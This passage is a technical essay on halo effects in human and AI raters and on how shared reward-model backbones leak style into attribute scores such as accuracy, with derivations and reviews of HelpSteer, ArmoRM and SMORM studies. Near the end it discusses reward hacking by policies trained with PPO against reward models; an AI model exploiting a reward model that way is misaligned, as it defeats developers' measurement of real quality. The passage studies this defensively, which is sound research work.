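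This method detects only halo effects that differ between judges. If all twelve models gave neat essays extra marks for argument, the Rasch model would mostly count those marks as essay quality. In the notation used for human raters, the method detects g, one judge's liking for one essay, but largely misses λb, the effect that style has on all judges.

The planned analysis compared the models' marks on the Portuguese essays with the human raters' marks on two sets of English ones. The models appeared to have more halo on average. But the models and the human raters had marked different essays using different rubrics, so Sunkavalli had the models mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the marks together. In this second analysis, the models appeared to have less halo on average than the human raters.

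| Comparison | AI judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, with different essays and rubrics | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 (set 7), 0.26 (set 8) |
| Same essays and traits, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The humans' measured halo rose sharply in the second analysis, although their marks hadn't changed. This is probably because eleven models and two people now determined the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who disagreed with the models about an essay would have residuals in the same direction on every trait, which the method counts as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans, as the first may have been to the models. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second check came only after the first result was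 known.

The study gives better evidence that AI judges differ. On the Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest halo, at 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 0.49. All twelve models' total marks had similar correlations with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), so someone choosing a judge by that figure couldn't tell which had the least halo. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) makes a similar point about marking second-language writing. Because good students tend to be good at everything, a judge can rank students well on every skill and still be poor at identifying a particular student's weak skills.

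### One criterion per call

The usual advice for reducing halo in an AI judge is to score each criterion in a separate call. This makes sense because a language model generates each token based on everything before it, so when the judge gives several scores in one output, the first score becomes part of the input for the second.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in one output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. Stureborg et al. also moved coherence to different positions in the scoring order, using GPT-3.5. Changing the order alone slightly reduced the correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts', from 0.40 when coherence came first to 0.36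 to 0.37 when it came third or fourth.

An AI judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on the same medical responses when criteria were judged separately and when they were judged together in one call. For Qwen3-32B, the separate and joint verdicts agreed on 89% of criteria, while repeating an identical call gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. Only 36% of responses got the same verdict on every criterion, but a response could have up to ten criteria, and a single change was enough to break the match. The paper treats the separate verdicts as the better ones and trains judges to reproduce them in joint calls. It checked quality against another AI judge, GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show that people would agree with the separate verdicts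 more often.

Separate calls make scores less alike. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models mark each competency in its own call, median halo on the same Portuguese essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. Inconsistent marking may explain part of this drop, as it may for the human workers who rated one criterion per day.

Two recent studies measured accuracy directly, and neither found a general benefit. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on about 5,000 judgments with human labels, drawn from nine sets of material that included chemistry answers, medical advice, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues. Each model judged everything twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

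The two methods were within five points of each other in accuracy in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and seven comparisons were inconclusive. In the other four, judging the whole rubric at once made Luna 5.3 points less accurate on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini 4.5 points less accurate on assistant replies, but made both about six points more accurate on learners' essays. Only the two gains remained statistically significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Both models had been marking the essays too harshly and became more lenient when they saw the whole rubric, so the gains may have little to do with how well they separated the criteria.

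Changing the method changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. But repeating the whole-rubric calls on a tenth of the material changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts, respectively, so about half of the difference was probably ordinary inconsistency between runs.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. People had compared each pair for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When the judges gave only verdicts, using a separate call for each attribute instead of one call for all of them made little difference on average. When the judges had to write a reason before each verdict, separate calls made every judge less accurate, by an average of 3.0 points on a measure that gives wins, losses and ties equal weight. Perhaps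 a judge is less likely to count a complaint about style under "truthfulness" when it can put it under "naturalness". Hu and colleagues had tried something similar by adding definitions of other aspects to the prompt, but found no consistent benefit.

Average accuracy can hide halo, because a general impression often gives the right answer when good qualities occur together. *Multi-Crit* (2025) studied models that judge responses to prompts with images. Joint scoring affected GPT-4o, GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro unevenly, but it generally made them less sensitive to trade-offs, where one response is better on one criterion and worse on another. Only 10.2% of the pairs in *PRIMEAPE* had such trade-offs. But at least 58% of its pairs had an overall winner and a tie on truthfulness, so a judge that let its overall preference decide truthfulness would have made many mistakes. If separate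 calls greatly reduced this kind of halo, average accuracy should have improved somewhat.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that different judges often made the same mistakes. They compared the three language models with Jev, a classifier that reads a whole rubric and returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On the 84 graded-scale errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time with separate calls and 96.8% with whole-rubric calls. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 88.1%.

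Shared errors can have causes other than a halo effect. The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics left out, and some of their labels may be wrong. Whatever the cause, scoring each criterion in a separate call did not remove it.

This makes sense if we write a judge's accuracy score, given after a clarity score s, as

a + λb + g + κs + e

where κ is the influence of the earlier score and the other terms are the same as for human raters. A separate call removes κs. It may also make g less consistent from one criterion to the next, since the judge no longer forms all its scores in one pass. It leaves λb alone, because the judge still reads the whole response, style included. Hu and colleagues' spelling mistakes lowered factual scores under exactly these conditions.

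Making a separate call for each criterion is still a reasonable default for writing labels, especially if the developer wants heads that can disagree. It costs less than the number of calls suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests, but the bill rose by 82% for Luna, 79% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, because most of the cost came from reasoning and explanations that the models produced for each criterion even in a combined call. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), the software they used, also includes an instruction to judge each criterion independently. This adds almost nothing to the bill, but the evidence that it helps is weak. For accuracy, a more direct approach would be to give the judge a trusted source to check each claim against, or to show it only the claims in plain wording. None of these studies measured how much either would reduce the effect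 of style.

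## Checking whether the labels already carry a halo

Developers should check ratings for a halo effect before training on them. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether anyone can detect one from the ratings alone.

### Real overlap or rater error

In 1981 Cooper treated much of the correlation between ratings as error, which he called illusory halo. He distinguished it from true halo, the correlation between qualities that really do go together. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt later cited him for the view that illusory halo comes from the rater's overall impression.

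In their 1993 critique, *Nature and consequences of halo error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt argued that every main part of the traditional view was wrong or doubtful, including the beliefs that halo is common and harmful. They concluded that it is "impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings".

An experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* gives each side some support. People rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the rated qualities were actually correlated. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and only extreme differences had a reliable effect. Raters therefore seem to supply much of the correlation themselves, as Cooper thought, but if so, the size of a correlation is a poor guide to how much of it is real.

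There is evidence that halo need not make ratings less accurate. According to *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, measures of halo are unrelated to measures of accuracy. In *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, ratings with more observed halo scored higher on two measures of accuracy.

This can happen because fluency is useful evidence of accuracy for a rater, just as it is for an accuracy head. Suppose accuracy and fluency correlate at 0.6, and a rater's own sense of an answer's accuracy is half signal and half noise. If she also takes fluency into account, the share of variance in accuracy that her best guess leaves unexplained falls from 50% to 39%. Better guesses may be all an employer needs, but a reward model trained on her marks would still leak fluency into its accuracy scores.

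Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, dispute the 1993 conclusion. Their statistical model sorts raters into two classes. Normal raters give high marks less readily on some criteria than on others, while halo raters apply one general standard to every criterion. In one set of marks for a German writing exam, the model flagged three of twelve raters as possible halo cases, although it fitted the marks no better than a simpler model without a halo class.

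This method would miss much of the halo that matters for a reward model. A rater who gives fluent answers extra marks for accuracy, but is stricter about accuracy than about clarity overall, could still look normal. If every rater ignored the differences between criteria, the model's difficulty estimates would be the same for every criterion. Removing the flagged raters may not help for long, either. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) found that the same raters' halo errors were very unstable from one set of behaviour to another, with a stability coefficient of about 0.2. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) refines the method by including the time raters spend on their marks.

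### What the HelpSteer correlations can mean

The two HelpSteer datasets show that a correlation can have many explanations. For the original, Wang and colleagues collected 37,120 responses from a single model and had one annotator rate each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses 21,362 responses from a wider and generally stronger group of models, with a few written by people. At least three annotators rated each response, and the final label is an average.

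The table gives each attribute's correlation with overall helpfulness and how much higher the helpfulness mark was, on average, for each extra point on the attribute. The second figure is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of helpfulness and divided by that of the attribute.

| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness per point, HelpSteer | Helpfulness per point, HelpSteer2 |
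|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues mostly explain the changes by real dependence between the attributes. Nearly all the HelpSteer2 responses were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so factual correctness did more to separate good responses from bad ones. They also infer that complexity and verbosity influenced the annotators less than before.

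The last two columns support this only for verbosity. A correlation falls when an attribute varies less, even if its relationship with helpfulness stays the same. The standard deviation of coherence fell from 0.77 in HelpSteer to 0.65 in HelpSteer2, while that of helpfulness rose from 0.98 to 1.27. An extra point of coherence or complexity went with a larger gain in helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, although both correlations were lower. The lower coherence correlation is therefore not a sign of less halo.

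Overlapping definitions probably account for much of the correctness figure. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and correctness includes completeness. If a user asks for ten items and gets five, the response should lose marks on both attributes. Coherence is easier to separate. In one of the guidelines' examples, a response that tells someone with eczema their soul may be tainted gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence.

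Agreement between annotators provides another clue. In HelpSteer2, it was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness after filtering, on a statistic that works much like a correlation. If each annotator's errors on the two attributes were independent, the averages of three annotators could not correlate above about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. They actually correlated at 0.94. The excess is small, but it was probably much larger in HelpSteer. If HelpSteer's annotators agreed only as well as HelpSteer2's did at first, the limit for a single annotator would be 0.47, but the actual correlation was 0.85.

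Annotators who misjudged correctness therefore tended to misjudge helpfulness in the same direction. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary oversight. For example, an annotator who misses a wrong date for the fall of the Berlin Wall will rate the answer too high on correctness and, because they believe it is correct, too high on helpfulness.

For leakage, correctness and coherence are a more important pair, since neither is meant to include the other. The published HelpSteer figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between them. Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, yet it adds almost nothing once correctness is known: correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, and the other four attributes together explain 73.0%. The HelpSteer2 correlations only place the figure between 0.18 and 0.76, though anyone with the ratings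 can calculate it directly.

One would expect a correlation of 0.7 or more from annotators who trust well-written answers, but it could also come from a weak model that writes garbled answers when it hasn't learned the facts.

### Annotators' own explanations

When Wang and colleagues collected preferences for HelpSteer2-Preference, they asked annotators to explain their choices and had a language model classify the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned a stylistic factor. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked.

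However, "stylistic" covered only tone, such as whether a response was friendly, funny or persuasive. The researchers counted writing quality and structure separately. Using the language model, they found that 38.0% of explanations discussed how well written a response was and 13.5% discussed how well structured it was. These are legitimate reasons for an overall preference, and the guidelines listed formatting and clarity as considerations after instruction-following and correctness. But annotators noticed the writing far more often than the 5.9% figure suggests.

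Style may also have influenced annotators without their noticing, as the lecturer's warmth influenced Nisbett and Wilson's students. An annotator who trusts an answer because it sounds confident will probably write that it was more accurate, and the language model will then classify that explanation under correctness. The halo could therefore be large even if few explanations are classified as stylistic.

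### Private and shared halo

Comparing different raters' marks for the same outputs gives a better test. Suppose raters mark answers for accuracy and clarity, and the answers' true accuracy and clarity each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. Halo adds the same amount to both of a rater's marks for an answer, and this amount has a variance of 0.5 across answers. Each mark also contains independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The example assumes that halo is unrelated to the true correlation, as Solomonson and Lance found.

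Each mark then has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The covariance between a rater's two marks is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so their correlation is 0.8/2 = 0.40.

Averaging over raters reduces private halo, which is each rater's own liking for particular answers. It doesn't reduce shared halo, such as a general trust in confident prose. With private halo, averaging four raters cuts the variance of the halo and of the noise from 0.5 to 0.125 each, so the correlation between the two attributes' average ratings is (0.3 + 0.125)/(1 + 0.125 + 0.125) = 0.34. If the halo is shared, its variance stays at 0.5 and the correlation is (0.3 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 0.49.

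| Correlation between | Private halo | Shared halo |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's accuracy and clarity marks | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One rater's accuracy mark and another's clarity mark | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Two raters' accuracy marks | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average accuracy and clarity marks, four raters | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Average accuracy and clarity marks, very many raters | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Private halo shows up as a gap between the within-rater correlation (0.40) and the cross-rater correlation (0.15). Any dataset that records who gave each mark, with at least two raters per output, already allows this comparison. With shared halo, the two correlations are equal, and the correlation between the averaged marks approaches 0.53 instead of the true 0.3 as the number of raters grows.

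No other statistic in the table would reveal the shared halo either. If accuracy and clarity each had a variance of 1.5 in the answers and a real correlation of 0.53, raters with no halo would produce every number in the right-hand column. So for shared halo, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt were right that correlations alone can't distinguish halo from a real correlation between the attributes.

Shared halo also makes the ratings look more reliable, raising agreement between two raters from 0.50 to 0.75. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a real case from ten nursing homes, where independent raters agreed well but their ratings still showed halo. The common practice of filtering labels by agreement should reduce private halo, which makes raters disagree, but it leaves shared halo in place. In HelpSteer2, for example, Wang and colleagues kept the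 three annotations that agreed most for each response, and they and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, ran a similar comparison on 2,000 school essays. Four groups of 40 raters each marked a single trait: development of ideas, organisation, voice or conventions (the mechanics of writing). Another group marked all four. The correlation between traits averaged 0.67 when the same raters marked all four and 0.54 when a separate group marked each. In the group that marked all four, organisation marks correlated at 0.75 with voice marks, but only at 0.65 with those from the raters who marked only organisation.

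The difference between 0.67 and 0.54 is probably private halo, although the researchers didn't assign raters to groups at random. The remaining 0.54 could reflect real writing ability, a halo that all the groups shared, or both. Statistical modelling didn't resolve this. When Lai and colleagues fitted a model with only the four traits, the estimated correlation between development and conventions was 0.75. When they added a general factor for each way of marking, it fell to −0.11. The two general factors correlated at 0.91, so whatever affected the raters who marked everything also seemed to affect those who marked one trait. The researchers found this odd and suggested studying whether other aspects of an essay influence raters who mark only one trait.

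For AI-written labels, a second model can serve as the second rater. But different models often make the same mistakes, so similar correlations within and across models would be weak evidence that the labels are free of halo.

### Checks for a halo that everyone shares

Finding shared halo requires information from outside the ratings, such as an independent fact-check. Someone who hasn't seen the raters' marks checks a sample of answers against reliable sources, and the developer then compares the raters' accuracy marks for answers that the check found equally accurate. If the more fluent answers have higher marks, fluency probably influenced the raters. Hosking and colleagues did their own check and found errors that crowdworkers had missed in authoritative-sounding text.

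The check has to be very accurate. Suppose the checker's figures in the example contain noise with a variance of 0.5. A regression that predicts the raters' accuracy marks from checked accuracy and clarity would then give clarity a weight of 0.11, even if the raters had no halo, because clarity would help predict the accuracy that the checker missed. Expert ratings are a common substitute for a fact-check, but Eckes and Jin warn that they cost more and may also contain some halo.

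The HelpSteer2 guidelines suggest an easier check. Annotators were asked how confident they were in each correctness mark, with "unsure" for cases where they couldn't verify key information. If raters judge correctness by the quality of the writing when they don't know the facts, correctness and coherence should be more closely correlated among the unsure marks. A stronger correlation would only be a hint, since answers that are hard to verify may differ in other ways.

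The most direct test is to vary the prose of an answer while keeping its facts the same. A developer writes two versions of each answer, one with better prose than the other, and randomly assigns each version to a different rater. A difference in the average accuracy marks is then an effect of the prose, including any effect that all raters share. In the example, private halo and noise give each mark a variance of 1 around the average mark raters would give that version. The developer would need about 175 pairs of answers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3 points at the usual 5% significance level.

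Most rating projects have the resources to do this, but someone has to check that the rewritten versions make the same claims with the same certainty. If a rewrite drops a "probably", a careful rater would be right to score its accuracy differently.

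## What a shared backbone passes from one attribute to another

Even with perfect labels, the accuracy head's score can rise with style. All the heads use the same features, and if the developer trains the backbone along with them, training each head also changes the features that the others use.

### Why perpendicular heads can give correlated scores

Take linear heads, so that r_i = w_i·f. Across a large set of outputs, the features f vary around their average f̄, and each score varies around its own average by w_i·(f − f̄). The covariance of two scores is the average product of these deviations:

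Cov(r_i, r_j) = E[(w_i·(f − f̄))(w_j·(f − f̄))] = w_i·Σ·w_j

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere.

The correlation between two heads' scores depends on the feature covariance Σ as well as the weights, so the angle between the weights is not enough to show whether the heads are independent. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The accuracy head has weights (1, 0) and the clarity head has weights (0, 1). The weights are perpendicular and the heads use no feature in common, yet their scores correlate at 0.6 because the features do. If the clarity head's weights were (−0.6, 1), the scores would be uncorrelated, although the angle between the weights would be about 121 degrees. Perpendicular weights guarantee uncorrelated scores only if the features are uncorrelated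 and have equal variances.

The angle between two heads also depends on the units of the features. Heads with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we multiply the first feature by ten and divide both heads' weights on it by ten, every score stays the same, but the heads now point in almost opposite directions.

Leakage depends on how the features respond to an edit. If improving the prose shifts the features by a vector d, the accuracy score changes by w_accuracy·d. In the first example, an edit that moves only the second feature does not change the accuracy score, despite the correlation of 0.6. If the same edit also moves the first feature by 0.3, the accuracy score rises by 0.3. A developer can calculate Σ from any batch of outputs but needs edited outputs to find d.

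### When the backbone is frozen

ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 attributes, is a convenient case because training its heads did not change its backbone. Wang and colleagues started with a Llama-3 8B model that several of them had helped train on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze it, ran rated responses from eight datasets through it and saved the final-token features. They then fitted 19 linear heads to predict the ratings from these features, using an ordinary regression solver on a CPU.

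Write f_n for the saved features of response n and ℓ_nk for its rating on attribute k. The total squared error is

Σ_n Σ_k (w_k·f_n − ℓ_nk)² = Σ_n (w_1·f_n − ℓ_n1)² + … + Σ_n (w_19·f_n − ℓ_n19)²

The features are fixed, so each sum on the right contains the weights of only one head, and the solver can minimise each sum separately. Replacing every verbosity rating with a random number would leave the correctness head unchanged. A penalty on the size of each head's weights doesn't change this, and neither do larger heads. *IntelliAsk*, for example, adds up a separate classification loss for each of its transformer heads, which share only a frozen language model.

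Heads on a frozen backbone can't affect each other in training. If the accuracy head leaks, the cause must be its labels, the range of examples it learned from, or backbone features that don't separate accuracy from other attributes.

Two small cases show how labels and features can each cause leakage. Let a be accuracy and p be polish, independent of each other and each with a variance of 1. In the first case the backbone supplies both as separate features, but raters give polished answers extra credit, so the accuracy label is a + 0.5p. A head with weights α on a and β on p has an average squared error of

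(α − 1)² + (β − 0.5)²

which is zero at α = 1 and β = 0.5. The head has learned the raters' halo exactly. It would also get a perfect result on held-out labels from the same raters, so the usual validation test would reveal nothing.

In the second case the label is clean, just a, but the only feature the backbone supplies is the sum a + p. A head with weight α has an average squared error of

E[(α(a + p) − a)²] = (α − 1)² + α²

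The minimum is at α = 0.5, so the best accuracy head returns 0.5a + 0.5p. An improvement in polish raises the accuracy score as much as an equal improvement in accuracy does. A polish head fitted to clean polish labels would also return 0.5a + 0.5p. Although the attributes are uncorrelated, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, and more labels wouldn't change that.

Poor data coverage has a similar effect. Suppose the labels are clean and the features are separate, but every answer in the training set is as polished as it is accurate, so a = p. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then fits the data perfectly. A penalty on large weights favours an equal split, so the head again puts half its weight on polish.

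*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in single-score reward models for image captions. In one training set, a person had written every preferred caption and a model had written every rejected one, so the reward head learned to detect human authorship instead of quality. It did worse than chance on a benchmark where models had written both responses. When it chose the best of 16 captions, its choices contained more hallucinations than random ones in all four test settings.

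Most of ArmoRM's scores are highly correlated with its verbosity score, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of verbosity from each of the other scores before combining them. The heads were fitted independently, so this correlation didn't come from one head influencing another. Raters may have favoured long responses, or longer responses in the eight datasets may really have been better. The correlation could also come from the backbone, which had already learned to predict overall preference and may have encoded length and quality together, much like the feature a + p.

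### When the backbone is trained too

Developers often train the backbone because a frozen one may not supply the features they need. Zhang and colleagues compared single-score reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small general-purpose language model. Trained on 400,000 preference pairs, the model with a frozen backbone picked the better response 63.8% of the time on data like its training data, compared with 72.1% for the fully trained model. The fully trained model's advantage was smaller on two other test sets, at 7.0 and 1.7 percentage points.

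Other comparisons favour training the backbone less clearly. In *IntelliAsk*, replacing simple heads with transformer heads raised mean accuracy from 65% to 72%, and training the backbone then raised it to 73%. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a linear head on features from a few layers before the last did better than a fully trained model on one benchmark at the largest model size, though the researchers had stopped the full training early. None of these comparisons measured leakage.

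Once the backbone can change, the total loss no longer splits. Suppose the clarity score for a response is too high by e. If training could adjust the features of that response directly, a gradient step of size η would change them by −2ηe·w_clarity and would therefore change the accuracy score by

−2ηe·(w_accuracy·w_clarity)

A training step that corrects an error in the clarity score can also change the accuracy score, even if the accuracy score was already right. Perpendicular head weights would prevent this if training could adjust each response's features freely. But in a real network, all responses share the parameters that the step changes, so accuracy scores can change even when the heads are perpendicular.

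In multi-task learning, two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, which means that a small step to improve one task makes the other worse. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) uses this definition for policies that learn both chat and mathematics. Sharing a backbone can also do harm when the gradients barely conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports worse predictions from a shared backbone, although the gradients for electrical resistivity and hardness were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.0002. The paper attributes the decline to the slight negative value, but a cosine that close to zero can't explain much. Competition for the backbone's limited capacity is a more plausible cause.

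Sharing can also reduce leakage, because an accuracy head may need good information about polish to correct for it. In the earlier example, the backbone's only feature was a + p. If training a polish head makes the backbone supply a second feature, p plus noise with a variance of 0.25, the accuracy head can subtract polish from the mixture. Its best weights are about 0.83 on the first feature and −0.67 on the second, which give a score of 0.83a + 0.17p plus some noise. Polish now has a fifth as much effect on the score as accuracy, whereas before the two had equal effects.

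Regularisation, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, can have the opposite effect. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied networks that predict several numbers at once with a squared-error loss. Even slight regularisation collapsed the final features to as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict. The covariance of the labels determined the angles between the heads, so uncorrelated labels gave perpendicular heads.

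Their formulas show what could happen to a reward model that scores accuracy and clarity. Suppose the labels for both attributes are correct, have variances of 1 and correlate at 0.6. Let c be the product of the penalties on the features and the heads. As c approaches zero, the cosine of the angle between the heads approaches 1/3 and the correlation between the scores approaches 0.6, matching the labels. At c = 0.09, the accuracy score is 0.64 times the accuracy label plus 0.12 times the clarity label, and the scores correlate at 0.79, because regularisation shrinks the difference between the attributes by 47% but their sum by only 24%. If c is between 0.4 and 1.6, the difference vanishes and both heads return the same score.

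A penalty on each head separately couldn't do this, because the frozen-backbone problem would still split into one problem per head. Nobody has shown that the effect happens in reward models. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained small networks to control simulated robots, drive a simulated car and guess people's ages, in some cases for over a million passes through the data. Reward models based on language models usually train for only a few passes. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the analysis to layers before the last one, but it too concerns regression networks in general.

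The same theory implies that a backbone trained to predict one number should, if it collapses fully, put all its features on a single line. Every linear head later fitted to the frozen backbone would then rank responses in the same order or exactly the reverse. ArmoRM's backbone can't have collapsed that far, because with the 19 heads and a small network that weights them for each prompt, the model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the original single-score model.

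### The case for training heads together

Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed argument for sharing a backbone. Their model, SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), has a preference head and a set of attribute heads. The preference head learns from chosen and rejected responses with the Bradley-Terry loss, the attribute heads learn from ratings with a squared-error loss, and both losses train the backbone. The two datasets don't need to contain the same responses. After training, a developer can use the preference score r_s, the average attribute score r_m, or the mean of the two.

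Their first theorem connects the two scores. It states that for every response

r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε

where c and ε are constants, with c unrelated to the regularisation constant above. It assumes that the features have a bounded length, that they vary in every direction in both datasets, and that the attribute heads on average give chosen responses at least as high a total score as rejected ones. The constant c is the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in r_m, divided by the average gap in r_s.

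In the proof, Zhang and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared-error loss, which lets them write down the best weights for both kinds of head. They then split the attribute heads' weights into a part parallel to the preference head's weights and a remainder. The parallel part contributes c·r_s to the average attribute score. The remainder can lower that score by at most ε, because the features are bounded.

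The theorem supports less than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a high preference score ensures a respectable level of quality on the attributes. If c = 0.5 and ε = 1, a preference score of 2 guarantees only that r_m is at least 0, and a score of 4 only that it is at least 1, so the response that scores 2 could still have the higher r_m. For scores within fixed limits, an inequality of this form always holds if ε is large enough. How useful it is therefore depends on how small ε is, which the paper doesn't measure. The bound also covers only the average, so accuracy could be low if the other attributes make up for it.

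The proof also takes the features as given. The same inequality would apply to heads fitted on a frozen backbone, so it can't show that joint training produces better features. The case for better features depends on a second theorem, which states that each extra set of labels gives more information about the backbone's parameters and so reduces random error in the scores. This is plausible when labels are scarce and noisy. But the theorem assumes that the scores have no systematic error, and halo in the labels would violate that assumption. If raters give polished answers extra accuracy marks, more information only helps the model learn those inflated marks more precisely.

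The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. In the harder setting, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of prompts and used them to improve a Gemma 2B policy on another. They judged the results with a gold reward model, a larger single-score model trained on human preferences from the second collection. For best-of-n selection, they increased n from 1 to 405. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which makes reward hacking easier.

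SMORM's gold scores were well above every alternative's in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. One alternative, with separate heads for quality and length, had a gold score that rose slightly in best-of-n selection but fell in reinforcement learning. Another, which also trained the reward model to generate text, had the opposite problem. Averaging a separate preference model and attribute model avoided a decline, but in best-of-n selection it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. SMORM's preference score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. When the prompts came from the same collection as the training data, an ordinary preference model's gold score rose slowly and then fell during reinforcement learning, while SMORM's kept rising.

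These are good results against reward hacking, at least for small models. However, the gold model gives only one overall score, so the results don't show whether each attribute score measured what it was meant to measure.

Joint training also clearly improves overall quality scores when attribute labels are scarce. With HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses and 40,000 preference pairs, it raised the RewardBench score of the attribute heads on a Mistral 7B backbone from 66.0 to 79.9. With 240,000 rated responses from UltraFeedback and 400,000 pairs, the score rose only from 76.3 to 80.7. On Gemma 2B, however, the gain was larger with the bigger datasets, so scarcity doesn't fully explain the benefit. The jointly trained models were also trained on preference pairs that the attribute-only models lacked. When Zhang and colleagues derived the pairs from the existing attribute ratings, adding no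 new annotations, joint training still raised scores on a 3B model by 5.5 and 6.3 points, from near chance.

An attribute head can do well on RewardBench by predicting the overall preference, so a correctness head that turned into a general quality head might even gain points. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of RM-Bench is more informative about leakage, because the benchmark pairs a better answer with a worse one and varies which is more detailed. The table gives the better answer's average score minus the worse answer's, on a normalised scale.

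| Training | Style of the better answer | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ratings only | More detailed | −0.32 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Attribute ratings only | Same as the worse answer | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Attribute ratings only | More concise | 0.32 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 0.05 |
| SMORM | More detailed | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
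| SMORM | Same as the worse answer | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| SMORM | More concise | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.33 |

A correctness head free of leakage should give roughly the same difference whatever the style. The attribute-only model's difference ranged from −0.32 to 0.32, so extra detail lowered its correctness score enough that the worse answer scored higher. SMORM's difference was 0.43 or 0.44 in every case, while its complexity score still changed with style, as it should. This is the best evidence in the paper that joint training can reduce leakage as well as improve overall accuracy.

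SMORM's coherence and verbosity scores are less reassuring. When the answers had the same style but differed in key information, SMORM's coherence scores differed by 0.29, compared with 0.07 for the attribute-only model. Correctness may be leaking into coherence, although a wrong statement can also make an answer less coherent. SMORM also gave higher verbosity scores to the more concise answers. Either the analysis reverses the verbosity scale without saying so, or the head has learned something closer to how suitable an answer's length is.

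*Pragma-VL* extends the theoretical argument and reports a similar gain in a reward model for responses about images. The researchers tested one design that freezes the helpfulness and harmlessness heads before training another head to combine their scores. They preferred a second design, which trains the attribute scores and a weighted total together. On pairs whose labels differed by at least two points, joint training raised helpfulness accuracy from 92.6% to 94.6% and harmlessness accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6%. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so reproducing any halo in its ratings would count as accuracy.

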